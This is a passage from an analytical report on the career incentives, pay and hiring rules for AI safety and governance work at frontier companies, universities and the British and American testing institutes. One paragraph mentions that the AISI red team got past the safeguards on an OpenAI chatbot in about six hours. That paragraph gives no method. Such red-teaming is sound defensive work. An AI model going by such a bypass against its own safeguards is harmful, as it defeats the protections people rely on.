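The allegations about xAI are harsher. A former employee claimed that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, attributed some of the departures to a restructuring to make the company faster. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that Devin Kim, a former engineer, is suing xAI. He alleges that it fired him for raising safety concerns, shortly before he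 was due to present them to its leaders. If his account is true, it is a clear case of the personal risk that Ali's interviewees feared.

Departures of safety leaders are weaker evidence of low regard than they seem, because leaders in other roles leave the same companies too. Jimmy Ba, who led research and safety at xAI, left in February 2026. Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026) reports that the head of the reasoning team had left the day before, and that six of the 12 founders had now left. OpenAI lost its chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer at about the same time as its safety leader. Showing that low regard drives safety staff away would require comparing their turnover with that of other teams in the same company. Some safety staff also leave for similar work elsewhere. John Schulman, who led OpenAI's work on making models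 behave as intended, went to its rival Anthropic in 2024.

The best figure on resources is still Glass.ai's estimate that about 3% of staff at four frontier companies work full-time on safety. That small share doesn't prove safety work has low status, because legal departments are also small and product teams listen to them.

### Why prevention earns so little credit

The work is held in low regard partly because when prevention works, nothing happens, so people have nothing to take credit for. This is true at nearly every employer. Ahlawat's participants said that even when they got a product changed, they found it hard to evaluate the harm they had averted, which made it a struggle to keep their funding.

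A clean record is only weak evidence that a safety team works. Suppose, for illustration, that a company without a safety team has a 4% chance of a serious incident each year, and that a good team halves this to 2%. The chance of five years without an incident is then 0.98⁵ ≈ 90.4% with the team and 0.96⁵ ≈ 81.5% without it. A manager who starts out thinking the team is equally likely to have this effect or none should, after five clean years, raise the probability that it works from 50% to only about 53% (0.904 ÷ (0.904 + 0.815)). If there is at least one incident in those years, the manager should lower it to about 34%.

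A safety team gains very little credit when things go well and loses much more when they don't, even if its manager reasons perfectly. A team that lowers the yearly chance of a $1 billion incident by two percentage points saves $20 million a year on average, but this saving never appears in the accounts. A product manager whose new feature raises revenue by 5% can point to the increase within months.

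Pooling data across companies wouldn't help much, because there are far too few frontier AI companies. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 4% to 2% at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need a combined total of about 1,100 years of records from companies with a safety team, and as many from companies without one.

Failures, by contrast, get plenty of attention. Ahlawat's participants had more control over products during public crises, and some used these moments to extend their fixes to more products. Two participants who worked on generative AI said that people inside the company had already known about problems that dominated the news after a release, but that the problems had not been a priority. If an employee had successfully pushed for a fix before the release, there would have been no crisis to show why the work mattered.

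Testing partly avoids this problem because it produces a visible result. Someone who finds that a model can break into a network has something to publish, even if no attacker ever uses the model that way. Geoffrey Irving, who was chief scientist at AISI, notes in *Reflections on AISI* (2026) that governments in Britain and elsewhere widely noticed the institute's results on Mythos, an Anthropic model. An official who drafts a rule requiring such tests may prevent just as much harm but has much less to show for it.

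### Universities reward depth in one field

A university department usually hires to strengthen its own discipline, and has its own specialists judge the candidates. A computer science committee may not know how much credit to give an influential comment on a draft regulation, and a law faculty may not be able to tell whether a new audit method was hard to invent. Someone with five good papers in each field can look weaker to each committee than a specialist with eight in that committee's field. Journals and conferences add to the problem when their editors choose reviewers from a single field. This would explain why Reuel and her co-authors expect governance work to slow an academic's progress towards tenure.

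Grant review can disadvantage combined work even if no reviewer is prejudiced. Suppose a proposal has to please two reviewers, each of whom likes half the proposals they read. Two reviewers from the same field share many standards, so they might both like 40% of proposals. If they come from different fields and judge independently, they will both like only 25% (0.5 × 0.5).

Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in the Nature paper *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, analysed all 18,476 proposals submitted to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme over five years. They adapted a measure of biodiversity to calculate how far apart each proposal's fields were, so that physics combined with history scores higher than two branches of physics. They found that the more interdisciplinary a proposal was, the lower its chance of funding, even after allowing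 for the number of collaborators, the main field and the type of institution.

This is the strongest evidence for the claim, but it covers every academic subject in a single country and has no results specific to AI. The more interdisciplinary proposals may also have been worse on average, perhaps because good ones are harder to write. And AI safety has its own funders, who don't have to organise their panels by discipline.

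A later British study is more encouraging. *Interdisciplinary researchers attain better long-term funding performance* (Ye Sun, Giacomo Livan and colleagues, 2021) used data on more than 44,000 grants that UK research councils awarded between 2006 and 2018. It matched researchers funded across several disciplines with comparable specialists. The interdisciplinary researchers published work with less impact in the short run but eventually won more grants and more money. However, the data left out unsuccessful applications, so anyone who tried this kind of career and never won a grant is missing. Interdisciplinary work may well help the careers of those who stay in research long enough, but a junior academic on a two-year contract can't count on staying that long.

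Academics may also doubt that anyone needs to know both fields. *Disciplining Deliberation* (Fazelpour, 2024) links this doubt to how researchers think about trade-offs in machine learning. Of all the models a hospital could train, only some will meet a further requirement, such as being easy to interpret, and the most accurate of those can't beat the most accurate model overall. Many people conclude that the hospital has to choose between accurate decisions and understandable ones. Engineers can then calculate how much accuracy the hospital would lose by imposing the requirement, and leave philosophers or policymakers to decide whether the requirement is worth that loss.

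Fazelpour argues that this conclusion doesn't follow. The requirement may not reduce accuracy at all, since there are often many models with almost the same accuracy, and one of them may meet it. The model is also only one part of how a decision gets made. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that an opaque model diagnoses 92% of patients correctly, and doctors accept all its answers because they can't check them. A simpler model is right for 90%, but doctors can follow its reasoning and catch half of its mistakes without adding any of their own. Now 95% of patients get the right diagnosis. An engineer who compared only the two models would pick the wrong one, and a policymaker who accepted the engineer's figures would have no reason to object.

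### The "doomer" label

In June 2026, Zershaaneh Qureshi of 80,000 Hours interviewed Jasmine Sun, a journalist who reports on Silicon Valley's AI scene. Qureshi's summary describes "doomer", a mocking name for someone who fears that AI will lead to catastrophe, as the lowest-status label there. The word suggests a passive pessimist who would have vetoed the Industrial Revolution. Founders of companies such as Mechanize and Cluely, whose slogans are about replacing all human labour or cheating on everything, get more admiration.

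Sun says that "doomer" has been an extremely effective insult in Washington. She thinks the label matters mainly because it influences what young people do with their lives. If caution looks embarrassing, some who might have worked on safety will work on making models more capable. People in combined roles are probably more exposed to the insult than laboratory researchers, because they often propose rules that would slow somebody down. The summary describes technical safety research as better protected, partly because prominent AI pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton have raised the alarm.

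Sun's evidence is informal. She had long off-the-record conversations with researchers at frontier companies and went to their parties and conferences, but she doesn't say how many people changed their plans because of the "doomer" label. The available numbers show no obvious deterrent effect. Fellowships still turn away most of their applicants, and more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which suggests that plenty of people inside the industry will risk being called doomers. Sun could still be right, because the applicants may come from circles where worrying about AI is respectable, and without the label there might have been twice as many.

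Attitudes in Washington also seem to be changing. In February 2026, according to Qureshi's summary, policymakers still saw AI systems as "stochastic parrots", programs that only repeat patterns from their training data. By Sun's next trip in March, they were urgently looking for ideas because their constituents were worried. Politicians may therefore want a safety expert's help even if they don't want to be seen agreeing with a doomer.

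### Whose expertise governments respect

Some critics think governments respect technical people too much. In *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy*, Mittelsteadt (2023), himself a computer scientist, argues that American officials hand AI policy to technologists and neglect the economists, lawyers and other specialists who understand its effects. By his count, 22 of the 26 members of the White House's National AI Advisory Committee were technologists, academic computer scientists or Silicon Valley executives.

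Mittelsteadt's most detailed example is a task force on a national AI research resource, which was to give researchers and students access to computing power and data. Congress required its 12 leaders to be technical experts. They produced a 104-page report with detailed plans for running the resource but only two paragraphs on the problem it would solve. Whether expensive computing keeps newcomers out of AI is a question for economists, and he cites market research suggesting that in most cases it doesn't. That finding seems doubtful for frontier models, which take enormous computing power to train, but the task force should have examined the question.

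His count has a weakness, since it groups executives with computer scientists, and an executive may know a lot about regulation and very little about code. He also admits that these advisory bodies have little direct authority. Not all governments behave this way, and the European Commission put a career official in charge of its AI safety unit.

Governments can lack technical capacity, as Mittelsteadt agrees they do, and still defer too much to technologists. A senator can listen intently to a famous computer scientist who testifies for an afternoon, while the agency that has to enforce the law employs hardly any engineers. The prestige then goes to outside technologists rather than to policy specialists, whom nobody invites to testify, or the technical staff who do the work inside government.

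If so, policy knowledge is the undervalued half of the combination, at least in the United States. This would fit what hiring managers told MATS about technically strong candidates who didn't know how a regulation gets made. Few ambitious engineers will spend a year learning how if they believe their technical credentials are enough to let them take part in policy discussions.

### Irving's case for posts outside the companies

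Senior researchers can undervalue government work too. When Irving left Google DeepMind for AISI, he thought he was giving up technical safety research to advise on policy, because most of the research he cared about seemed to fit better inside a company. In *Reflections on AISI* he calls this "a bad take" and attributes it, a little uncharitably, to his "AI lab blinders".

He now argues that safety teams in companies concentrate on a fairly narrow range of strategies. They do so partly because of groupthink and partly because they favour work that needs their privileged access to the newest models. It isn't clear that those strategies will be enough. An additional senior researcher at a company will probably work on one of them, whereas someone at an independent organisation can try an approach the companies have neglected. Government posts also let people influence decisions directly. In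 his first few days at AISI, Irving was asked to get the technical details right in the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety promises by AI companies.

In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving described technical work close to policy as "even more understaffed" than the rest of AI safety, especially at senior levels. He thought more technical safety researchers should move into this work, though it would be bad if all of them did.

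A unique post outside the companies can matter more than another senior post inside one, depending on who would otherwise fill each. Suppose a company already has thirty senior safety researchers and a strong runner-up for its next vacancy. The person who takes the job adds only the difference between their work and the runner-up's. If a government institute would otherwise leave its post empty for a year, the person who takes it adds a whole year of work. But a company's head of safety who can stop a release probably matters more than a ministry's tenth adviser. Irving also accepts that some research goes most smoothly inside a company, for example when it needs full access to the inner workings of the latest models.

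He isn't a neutral judge. Both essays encourage readers to apply to AISI, and when Tom Reed interviewed him in June 2026, he was cofounder and chief scientist of Resolution, a new non-profit with a portfolio of neglected, speculative research projects. But he also left a leading AI company to do this kind of work.

Government service doesn't seem to have hurt Irving's reputation. TIME's *Geoffrey Irving* calls him one of the most respected names in the field. But he had already spent eight years in industry, including at OpenAI and DeepMind, and could probably have gone back. A 28-year-old without a reputation takes a bigger risk by joining a ministry.

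### Where the claim holds

The claim that people see combined work as second-rate has its best statistical support in universities, though the data cover only interdisciplinary research in general. In product companies, the interviews point to a lack of authority much more than a lack of respect. The evidence on frontier AI companies is too thin to judge, because the news reports don't compare these teams with others. In American government, the claim fits policy specialists and in-house technical staff better than visiting technologists.

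Newcomers are the least likely to hold the work in low regard, given how many people compete for every fellowship place. But these applicants don't decide who gets tenure, a promotion or a say over a release. A researcher drawn to the work at 25 can find at 35 that a hiring committee would have preferred ten years of papers on a single topic.

Researchers could test this directly by asking hiring managers and academic committees to rate a CV, varying only whether the candidate spent the last two years at a government institute or on a frontier company's safety team. With about 170 ratings of each version, they would have a good chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 35% in the share of raters who would invite the candidate to an interview.

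## Setting pay

Many employers publish the salaries they offer, so job-seekers can compare them before they apply. In May 2026, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems* reported an offer of $295,000 to $445,000 for a safety researcher to prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable versions of themselves. By October, the range in OpenAI's *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety* was $380,000 to $500,000, 29% more at the bottom and 12% more at the top. The job includes prototyping ways to verify compliance with future AI safety agreements, which is technical AI governance.

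### What technical staff can earn

Comparing that safety post with two that involve making models more capable can show whether safety work pays less than other technical work. OpenAI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, RL/Reasoning* will improve how models reason, and Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pretraining* will work on the first, very expensive stage of training. Anthropic also advertised a post in reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good results. OpenAI's *Researcher, Pretraining Safety* (2025) is an older safety post.

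In government, CAISI hires through its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Two of CAISI's notices are NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* and *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026). The closest equivalent from the AI Security Institute (AISI) is *Research Engineer*. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research charity for data science and AI, isn't an AI safety organisation, but its salaries give some idea of what a non-profit in London pays.

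The table gives the date of posting or closing where the employer states one, and otherwise a month when the notice was online.

| Employer and post | Advertised yearly salary | Equity | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, pretraining safety | $310,000–$460,000 | Extra | October 2025 |
| OpenAI, self-improvement safety | $380,000–$500,000 | Extra | October 2026 |
| OpenAI, reasoning | $295,000–$445,000 | Extra | November 2026 |
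| Anthropic, reinforcement learning | $280,000–$425,000 | Extra | January 2026 |
| Anthropic, pretraining | $350,000–$850,000 | Not stated | June 2026 |
| NIST, CAISI research scientist | $120,579–$195,200 | None | December 2025 |
| NIST, CAISI technical staff | $121,785–$197,200 | None | February 2026 |
| AI Security Institute, research engineer | £65,000–£145,000 | None | June 2026 |
| Alan Turing Institute, research fellow | £70,179–£76,027 | None | 2026 |
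| Alan Turing Institute, research engineer | £45,505–£51,241 | None | August 2026 |

OpenAI doesn't appear to pay safety researchers lower salaries than its other researchers. In August, it offered the same range for a researcher on frontier risks as it later offered for one on reasoning. Its range for self-improvement safety, $380,000 to $500,000, matches what it offered in June for a product research post. Equity (shares in the company) could still favour one group, but OpenAI doesn't publish those amounts. Anthropic's $850,000 maximum is far above any of the safety figures, but its range is so wide that it probably covers several levels of seniority.

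Government pay is much lower. CAISI's maximum salary is a third below the minimum for OpenAI's reasoning post, not counting equity. CAISI has an office in San Francisco, so it competes for staff in OpenAI's home city. AISI faces the same competition in London, where OpenAI also advertises the self-improvement safety post. Even at $1.40 to the pound, $380,000 is about £271,000, nearly twice AISI's highest salary.

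The EU AI Office pays by grade on the EU's fixed scales. Its gross salaries are hard to compare with other employers' because staff pay an EU tax instead of national income tax, and many who move to Brussels from abroad get an expatriation allowance. A candidate should compare take-home pay, and a recruiter who wants to attract someone from London or San Francisco should calculate it for them.

### Policy staff earn less than technical staff

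Within companies, the pay gap is between technical and policy work. OpenAI's *Model Policy Manager*, a senior post, pays $207,000 to $295,000. The person hired decides how models should respond to questions about dangerous biology and chemistry, and turns those decisions into training data and tests. OpenAI's *Research Scientist / Research Engineer — Early Career Cohort* (2026) pays a flat $295,000, so a biosecurity specialist at the top of the policy range earns the same salary as an early-career researcher.

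Combined roles at OpenAI also pay less than research. Its *Agent Standards Specialist, Global Affairs* role pays $171,000 to $280,000 for someone who can write technical specifications for AI agents and negotiate them in standards bodies. Its *Senior Technical Advisor, National Security Policy, Global Affairs* role (2026) pays $136,800 to $325,000, so a strong candidate could earn more than a junior researcher. OpenAI offers its lead on relations with Congress $252,000 to $280,000, which suggests that technical knowledge adds little to a policy salary there.

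Pay for policy and technical jobs is closer at Anthropic, which advertised $265,000 to $295,000 for a public policy specialist with a record of translating technical practices into regulatory strategies, and $280,000 to $425,000 for work in reinforcement learning.

The gap between technical and non-technical pay is unusually easy to see at the AI Security Institute (AISI), because it comes from a separate allowance. The institute's *Delivery Advisor, Red Team* is a non-technical post that includes briefing officials, running contracts and presenting research to the Prime Minister's office. New entrants in London start on £47,355. A Level 4 research engineer has the same base salary but also gets a technical allowance of £37,645 to £47,645, which roughly doubles it.

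The engineer probably has better offers elsewhere, so the allowance makes sense. But if it is tied to the post, an engineer who moves into a delivery job to learn how government works would lose about half their pay. A public employer that wants more people with both skills could let staff keep the allowance for a year or two after such a move, or pay it to anyone who passes the technical test, whatever their job title.

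### Why nobody pays the full value of a prevented harm

A company can charge customers for a better model, but not everyone its safety work protects from cyberattacks. Economists call this protection a public good, because nobody can exclude people who don't pay for it and one person's safety doesn't reduce anyone else's. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, lists "highly distributed risks despite concentrated rewards" among the industry features that make large-scale harm more likely.

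Suppose (the figures are invented) that a safety researcher costs a company $400,000 a year, and that the company would bear 10% of the damage from an accident through lawsuits and lost sales. Society gains from hiring the researcher if their work prevents more than $400,000 of expected damage a year, but the company gains only if it prevents more than $4 million. The company will therefore not fund posts that would prevent between $400,000 and $4 million of damage a year. If courts made it pay for half the damage, it would fund any post that prevented more than $800,000.

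This seems to conflict with OpenAI paying safety researchers as much as others. It probably does so because most of them could work on capabilities instead, so a company has to match capabilities salaries to hire any. If so, the public-good problem would lead to too few safety posts rather than lower pay. Glass.ai's low count of safety staff is consistent with this, although nobody knows what the right number would be.

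Policy specialists have less bargaining power than researchers because few of them could move straight into a research job. Their alternatives are government, law firms and think tanks, most of which pay less than a frontier company. Someone who can do both jobs could bargain for a researcher's salary, but only if the employer believes they would otherwise do research.

The standard solution to a public-good problem is for a government to tax everyone who benefits. Britain can't do this for AI safety, because harm from AI crosses borders and Britain has less than 1% of the world's population. If an AISI test leads a company to fix a dangerous model, most of the people protected live elsewhere. British taxpayers therefore have reason to fund some of this work, but less than the world as a whole would want. Donors to non-profits are in the same position.

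### How much pay people will give up

A public employer may not need to match company salaries, because workers will accept less pay for a job with other attractions and demand more for one with drawbacks. These pay differences, called compensating differentials, are hard to measure because the best scientists tend to get both higher salaries and more freedom. A simple comparison of jobs can therefore make it look as if scientists give up no pay for freedom.

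In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), Scott Stern compared several job offers made to the same person, using a sample of biologists finishing postdoctoral research. He estimated that jobs that let them publish and pursue their own research paid roughly a quarter less than their other offers. The difference remained when he left out academic jobs, but it didn't show up when he compared offers across different people.

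Taking 25% off OpenAI's early-career salary of $295,000 leaves $221,250, which is $24,050 more than the most CAISI can pay, without counting equity. Candidates may also want extra pay for the drawbacks of government posts. The 25% figure is only a rough guide for AI, because Stern's biologists faced a different market decades ago and a frontier company can offer researchers plenty of interesting science.

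The discount probably also shrinks as an organisation grows. The first ten people to join a government institute are those who care most about its mission. To hire a hundred, it has to attract people who care less and will give up less pay. A director who hired the founding staff on low salaries may therefore have to offer later recruits more.

Two CSET surveys from 2020 give some evidence of what AI researchers want. *Career Preferences of AI Talent*, by Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot, surveyed recent graduates of leading American doctoral programmes in AI, who weighed the technical interest of the work as well as pay. In the second survey, most American AI professionals were positive or neutral about work funded by the Pentagon, and they were more willing to do it when the project had a humanitarian purpose. Both surveys predate the recent rise in AI salaries, and neither was about combined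 roles.

A survey could measure how much salary people would give up by asking them to choose between pairs of invented jobs, for example one at $300,000 with no freedom to publish and one at $220,000 with full freedom, and varying the amounts. Asking whether salary is important can't show this. An employer could run such a survey cheaply with its own applicants, including those who turned down its offers.

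*Growing and Retaining AI Talent for the United States Government* (Raff, 2018) suggests cheaper ways to attract staff, such as enough computing power, quick approval for conference travel and the freedom to turn down bad projects. AISI already advertises several benefits of this kind, including a stipend for learning and "freedom to pursue research bets without product pressure".

### Does higher pay put off committed people?

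Some public managers worry that higher salaries will attract people who care only about money. Economists have tested this with randomised experiments, though none involved AI specialists.

In 2011, a Mexican government programme was hiring community development agents to work in poor municipalities. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, randomly chose which recruitment sites would advertise 5,000 pesos a month and which 3,750. The higher wage attracted applicants who scored better on an intelligence test and had earned more in previous jobs, and they were no less motivated by public service. It also raised the share of chosen candidates who accepted the job by about 15 percentage points, or roughly 35%. The researchers measured who applied and who accepted, but not how well they did the job.

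*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in Zambia that varied the career prospects advertised to applicants instead of the pay. The government was recruiting for a new community health job in 48 districts. Posters in half the districts emphasised a career in the civil service, and posters in the other half emphasised service to the community. Everyone hired did the same job with the same pay and prospects, so later differences between the two groups came from who had applied.

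The career posters attracted some less public-spirited applicants, but these were mostly weaker candidates whom the selectors rejected. The people hired were more able than those in districts where the posters had emphasised service, and just as committed. They made 29% more household visits, and child malnutrition in their areas fell by about 25% compared with the service-poster districts.

Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, found the opposite problem in Uganda. The non-profit BRAC was recruiting health promoters, whose earnings depended partly on sales, in villages where the job was new. Deserranno randomly varied the earnings that potential applicants were told to expect. Higher figures attracted more applicants and filled more vacancies, but people also took them as a sign that the job did less for the community. Fewer strongly public-spirited people applied, although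 such people tended to stay longer and perform better.

The results probably differ for two reasons. The Ugandan applicants knew little about the job, so they used the pay to guess what it involved. BRAC also had trouble filling some posts, so it had less choice among applicants, whereas the Zambian selectors could reject the weaker ones. Higher pay is therefore most likely to do harm when a job is unfamiliar and the employer takes almost anyone who applies.

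Neither condition fits AISI or CAISI very well. Most AI specialists can read what these institutes publish and judge for themselves whether the work is useful, without relying on the salary as a signal. Someone who cares only about money would also earn more at a frontier company, even if a government institute raised its pay by $50,000. The greater danger is that higher pay attracts weaker candidates who couldn't get a company job and for whom $190,000 would be a large raise. A work test should screen out many of them, but senior staff have to mark it.

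The new combined roles may be closer to the Ugandan case. If a ministry creates a post called "AI policy engineer" and advertises it mainly through its salary, applicants may assume the job involves buying software. The job notice should describe two or three decisions the person would influence.

An employer could repeat the Zambian experiment at almost no cost. It could send half of a group of universities a notice that emphasises career prospects and the other half one that emphasises public service, with the same terms in both. It could then compare test scores and how long the recruits stay. Varying the salary would be harder, because AI applicants talk to each other and would soon discover the difference.

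### What a public employer can legally do

Raising the pay scale is the most direct option. Raff noted in 2018 that the average American data scientist earned $120,931, about as much as an official in the middle of the government's highest ordinary grade. To match that average, an agency would have to hire at a senior level, with almost no room for later raises. CAISI's lowest salary in 2026 is only $854 above the 2018 average.

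NIST tells applicants that its own pay-for-performance system gives it more flexibility than most agencies have. But most federal salaries are capped at the rate for level IV of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for senior political appointees, which is also $197,200 in 2026. NIST can't exceed that cap just because a candidate has a better offer. A special scale also creates resentment when new technical staff earn more than the managers who supervise them.

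An allowance lets an employer raise pay for some staff without changing everyone's base salary. AISI's engineers are outside the British government's usual pay framework for digital staff, and the AI Security Institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* tells applicants that the technical allowance is ordinary pay they can spend as they like. A department needs approval from the centre of government for such an arrangement, and the allowance doesn't count towards a pension. At Level 7, AISI contributes 28.97% of the £74,605 base, or about £21,600 a year. If it contributed the same percentage of the full £145,000, the contribution would be about £20,400 higher.

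Direct hiring makes recruitment faster but doesn't raise pay. In the United States, the Office of Personnel Management can allow it where an agency has a severe shortage of candidates or a critical need. CAISI used this authority for its technical posts in February 2026. When NIST hires this way, it doesn't rank applicants or give preference to veterans, and it sends everyone who meets the minimum requirements to the hiring manager. The authority isn't only for engineers. NIST used it for a social scientist post managing partnerships with frontier companies.

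The main risk of direct hiring is favouritism, because a manager can choose a former colleague without ranking the other applicants. Requiring the same work test for everyone would reduce that risk. Direct hiring is useless without funded vacancies. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated on 30 September 2026, shows that none of the institute's six teams was hiring. The legal finding of a "severe shortage" that justified direct hiring in February concerned the supply of candidates and didn't commit anyone to fund posts.

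Secondment brings in someone who remains employed elsewhere. Under the US Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a university or an eligible non-profit can lend an employee to a federal agency for two years, extendable by two more. The home employer can keep paying its usual salary, so this is one of the few legal ways to pay a federal AI expert more than the cap. For-profit companies can't take part. Britain allows secondments from industry, but a researcher lent by a frontier AI company shouldn't test that company's models, and may be reluctant to annoy an employer they will soon rejoin.

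Part-time advisory roles suit people who won't leave a well-paid job. In the US, a "special government employee" can work for the government up to 130 days a year while keeping an outside job, subject to conflict-of-interest rules. A professor might work for an agency one day a week and help it choose a test. But part-time advisers can't be available whenever a company sends a reply, or supervise junior staff every day.

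Agencies can also pay contractors more than the federal scale allows. Raff recommends giving them real authority within teams, though he worked for Booz Allen Hamilton, a large government contractor. Contractors can't make decisions that the law reserves for officials, and an agency that relies on them may never build its own expertise. Outside employers don't always pay more. SURA, a consortium of universities, advertised a machine learning post at NIST for $84,480, well below CAISI's minimum salary.

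A donor might offer to top up officials' salaries. In the United States this is usually a crime, because section 209 of title 18 of the US Code bars outsiders from supplementing a federal employee's pay for government work. The law exempts special government employees, unpaid staff and some secondments. Even where a supplement is legal, the public may wonder whether the official is working for the donor. A donor can reduce that suspicion by publishing the terms and giving the money to a university that chooses whom to second.

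### One candidate over five years

A machine learning researcher early in her career might have one offer from OpenAI at $295,000 and another from a federal institute at $140,000. If both salaries grew by 4% a year, she would earn about $1,598,000 over five years at OpenAI and $758,000 at the institute, a gap of $840,000 before tax and excluding equity.

If she would accept a quarter less for government work, as Stern's biologists did for more scientific freedom, she would take the government job at $221,250, which is $81,250 more than it pays in the first year. A supplement of $50,000, also growing by 4%, would cover 32% of the full pay gap and 62% of the extra pay she would need to take the job.

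The table adds a case in which OpenAI also gives her shares worth $150,000 a year. That figure is invented, and real grants could be worth far more or nothing.

| First-year supplement | Share of five-year salary gap closed | Share closed if equity adds $150,000 a year | First-year cost for 50 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | 16% | 9% | $1.25 million |
| $50,000 | 32% | 17% | $2.5 million |
| $81,250 | 52% | 28% | $4.06 million |
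| $155,000 | 100% | 53% | $7.75 million |

The costs leave out employer taxes and pensions. The federal cap also limits what the institute could pay directly. With a $50,000 supplement she would earn $190,000 in the first year but $197,600 in the second, which is just over the 2026 cap. The $221,250 she wants is over it from the start. The institute would need a secondment from a university or a new law.

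Much of the money would go to people who would have taken the job anyway. Suppose the institute can fill 35 of its 50 posts without a supplement. Adding $50,000 to a $140,000 salary is a 36% rise, close to the 33% rise in Mexico that increased acceptances by about 35%. If AI specialists responded similarly, the institute would fill 47 posts. Paying the supplement to all 47 would cost $2.35 million a year, or nearly $200,000 for each of the 12 extra hires, on top of their ordinary salaries. The supplement might also attract better candidates to some of the other 35 posts, or encourage them to stay longer, which would make it better value.

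The institute could instead spend $2.5 million on raising the pay of ten senior people by $250,000 each, if it found a legal way to do so. At the rate in the earlier worked example, ten extra supervisors would open about 13 places for newcomers a year. This would be the better choice for an institute that is short of supervisors, but one with idle supervisors and empty junior posts should spend the money on juniors.

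## Making government posts worth taking and keeping

A government that can't match company salaries has to offer other things, such as early access to new models, influence over decisions and some confidence that the job will still exist in a year. Britain and the United States both announced institutes for testing advanced AI in November 2023. Other governments are copying the British one, the AI Security Institute (AISI). But the American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), lost two directors in 2026 and has stopped publishing its research.

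### AISI and CAISI compared

AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, that AI was advancing faster than even they had expected, according to a New York Times report in The Indian Express. The American institute began under an executive order by President Biden. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick shifted its focus to national security and foreign AI, as noted by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank.

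| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Money | £360 million over several years | $10 million from Congress in 2026, plus about $5 million from a loan |
| Staff | About 100 | Probably about 30 |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary | Voluntary, under agreements with five companies |
| Power over companies | None | None |
| Publication | Publishes research but keeps much of it private | Published model assessments until mid-2026 |
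| Leadership | Interim director since September 2025 | Acting director since July 2026 |
| Hiring | Technical allowance on top of civil service pay | Federal pay cap, with direct hiring when authorised |

Journalists' comparisons of the two budgets differ because they count CAISI's funding differently. The Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), counted only the $10 million from Congress and put CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* added half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund and put AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's. Both ratios imply that AISI gets $80 million to $90 million a year.

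CAISI's budget pays for few technical staff. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so $10 million would pay for 28 people and leave nothing for computing power. IFP estimates that CAISI needs $26 million a year to do a minimal version of the work the White House has assigned to it, and $84 million to do all of that work. IFP wants CAISI to grow, so the larger figure may be generous, but the administration itself has asked Congress for $27 million for 2027, slightly more than IFP's lower estimate. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, had already told a House hearing in January that CAISI could benefit from more resources (FedScoop, 2026).

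On paper, CAISI's access to models is as good as AISI's. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and said it had renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The agreements let it test models before release. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access to Anthropic's Mythos, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. But AISI doesn't get information about how companies train their best models, and neither institute can force a company to cooperate.

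AISI's access has produced more public results than CAISI's. Transformer notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on recent models list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI has a third of AISI's staff, so it would be expected to find fewer, and it may also have reported some privately.

Their mandates differ too. AISI concentrates on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of human behaviour. CAISI's focus areas include the spread of American AI through the economy and competition with China, according to a March presentation by NIST (2026). A researcher who wants to prevent catastrophes may find AISI's mission more appealing, regardless of salary.

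CAISI also has a smaller pool to recruit from, because US agencies can normally give ordinary civil service jobs only to American citizens. AISI, by contrast, was able to hire an American, Xander Davies, to lead its red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* lists other arrangements, such as guest research and work with non-profits.

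### What drew people to AISI

Davies, who is 25, chose AISI over a technology job in San Francisco after studying at Harvard. His team had recently taken about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot, and he told the New York Times that companies try to fix the problems his team finds and then report back. Few engineers his age have that much influence over products that millions of people use.

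Some recruits to AISI, many of whom gave up pay packages worth millions of dollars, call their time there a "tour of duty". The phrase suggests they see it as a few years of public service rather than a career. This probably makes the lower pay easier to accept, since they can go back to industry afterwards.

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who cofounded AISI and now chairs it, said he joined because he thinks AI matters and government has a role in getting it right. Geoffrey Irving, its former chief scientist, also valued the chance to influence decisions from his first days there.

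These people all took the job, and they had a reason to describe it favourably because they were speaking to a reporter or for AISI's own recruitment drive. Nobody seems to have published interviews with people who turned AISI down. AISI could learn more by asking everyone who declines an offer or resigns which single change would have led them to accept or stay. It could then publish the totals.

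### CAISI from April to November 2026

In April, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI. He was out within four days, though neither reported account of his departure questions his competence. According to the department, he was still going through onboarding when officials decided to "move in a different direction" (The Daily Signal, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). The Washington Post reported, according to MeriTalk, that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, which had been in a public dispute with the Pentagon since February.

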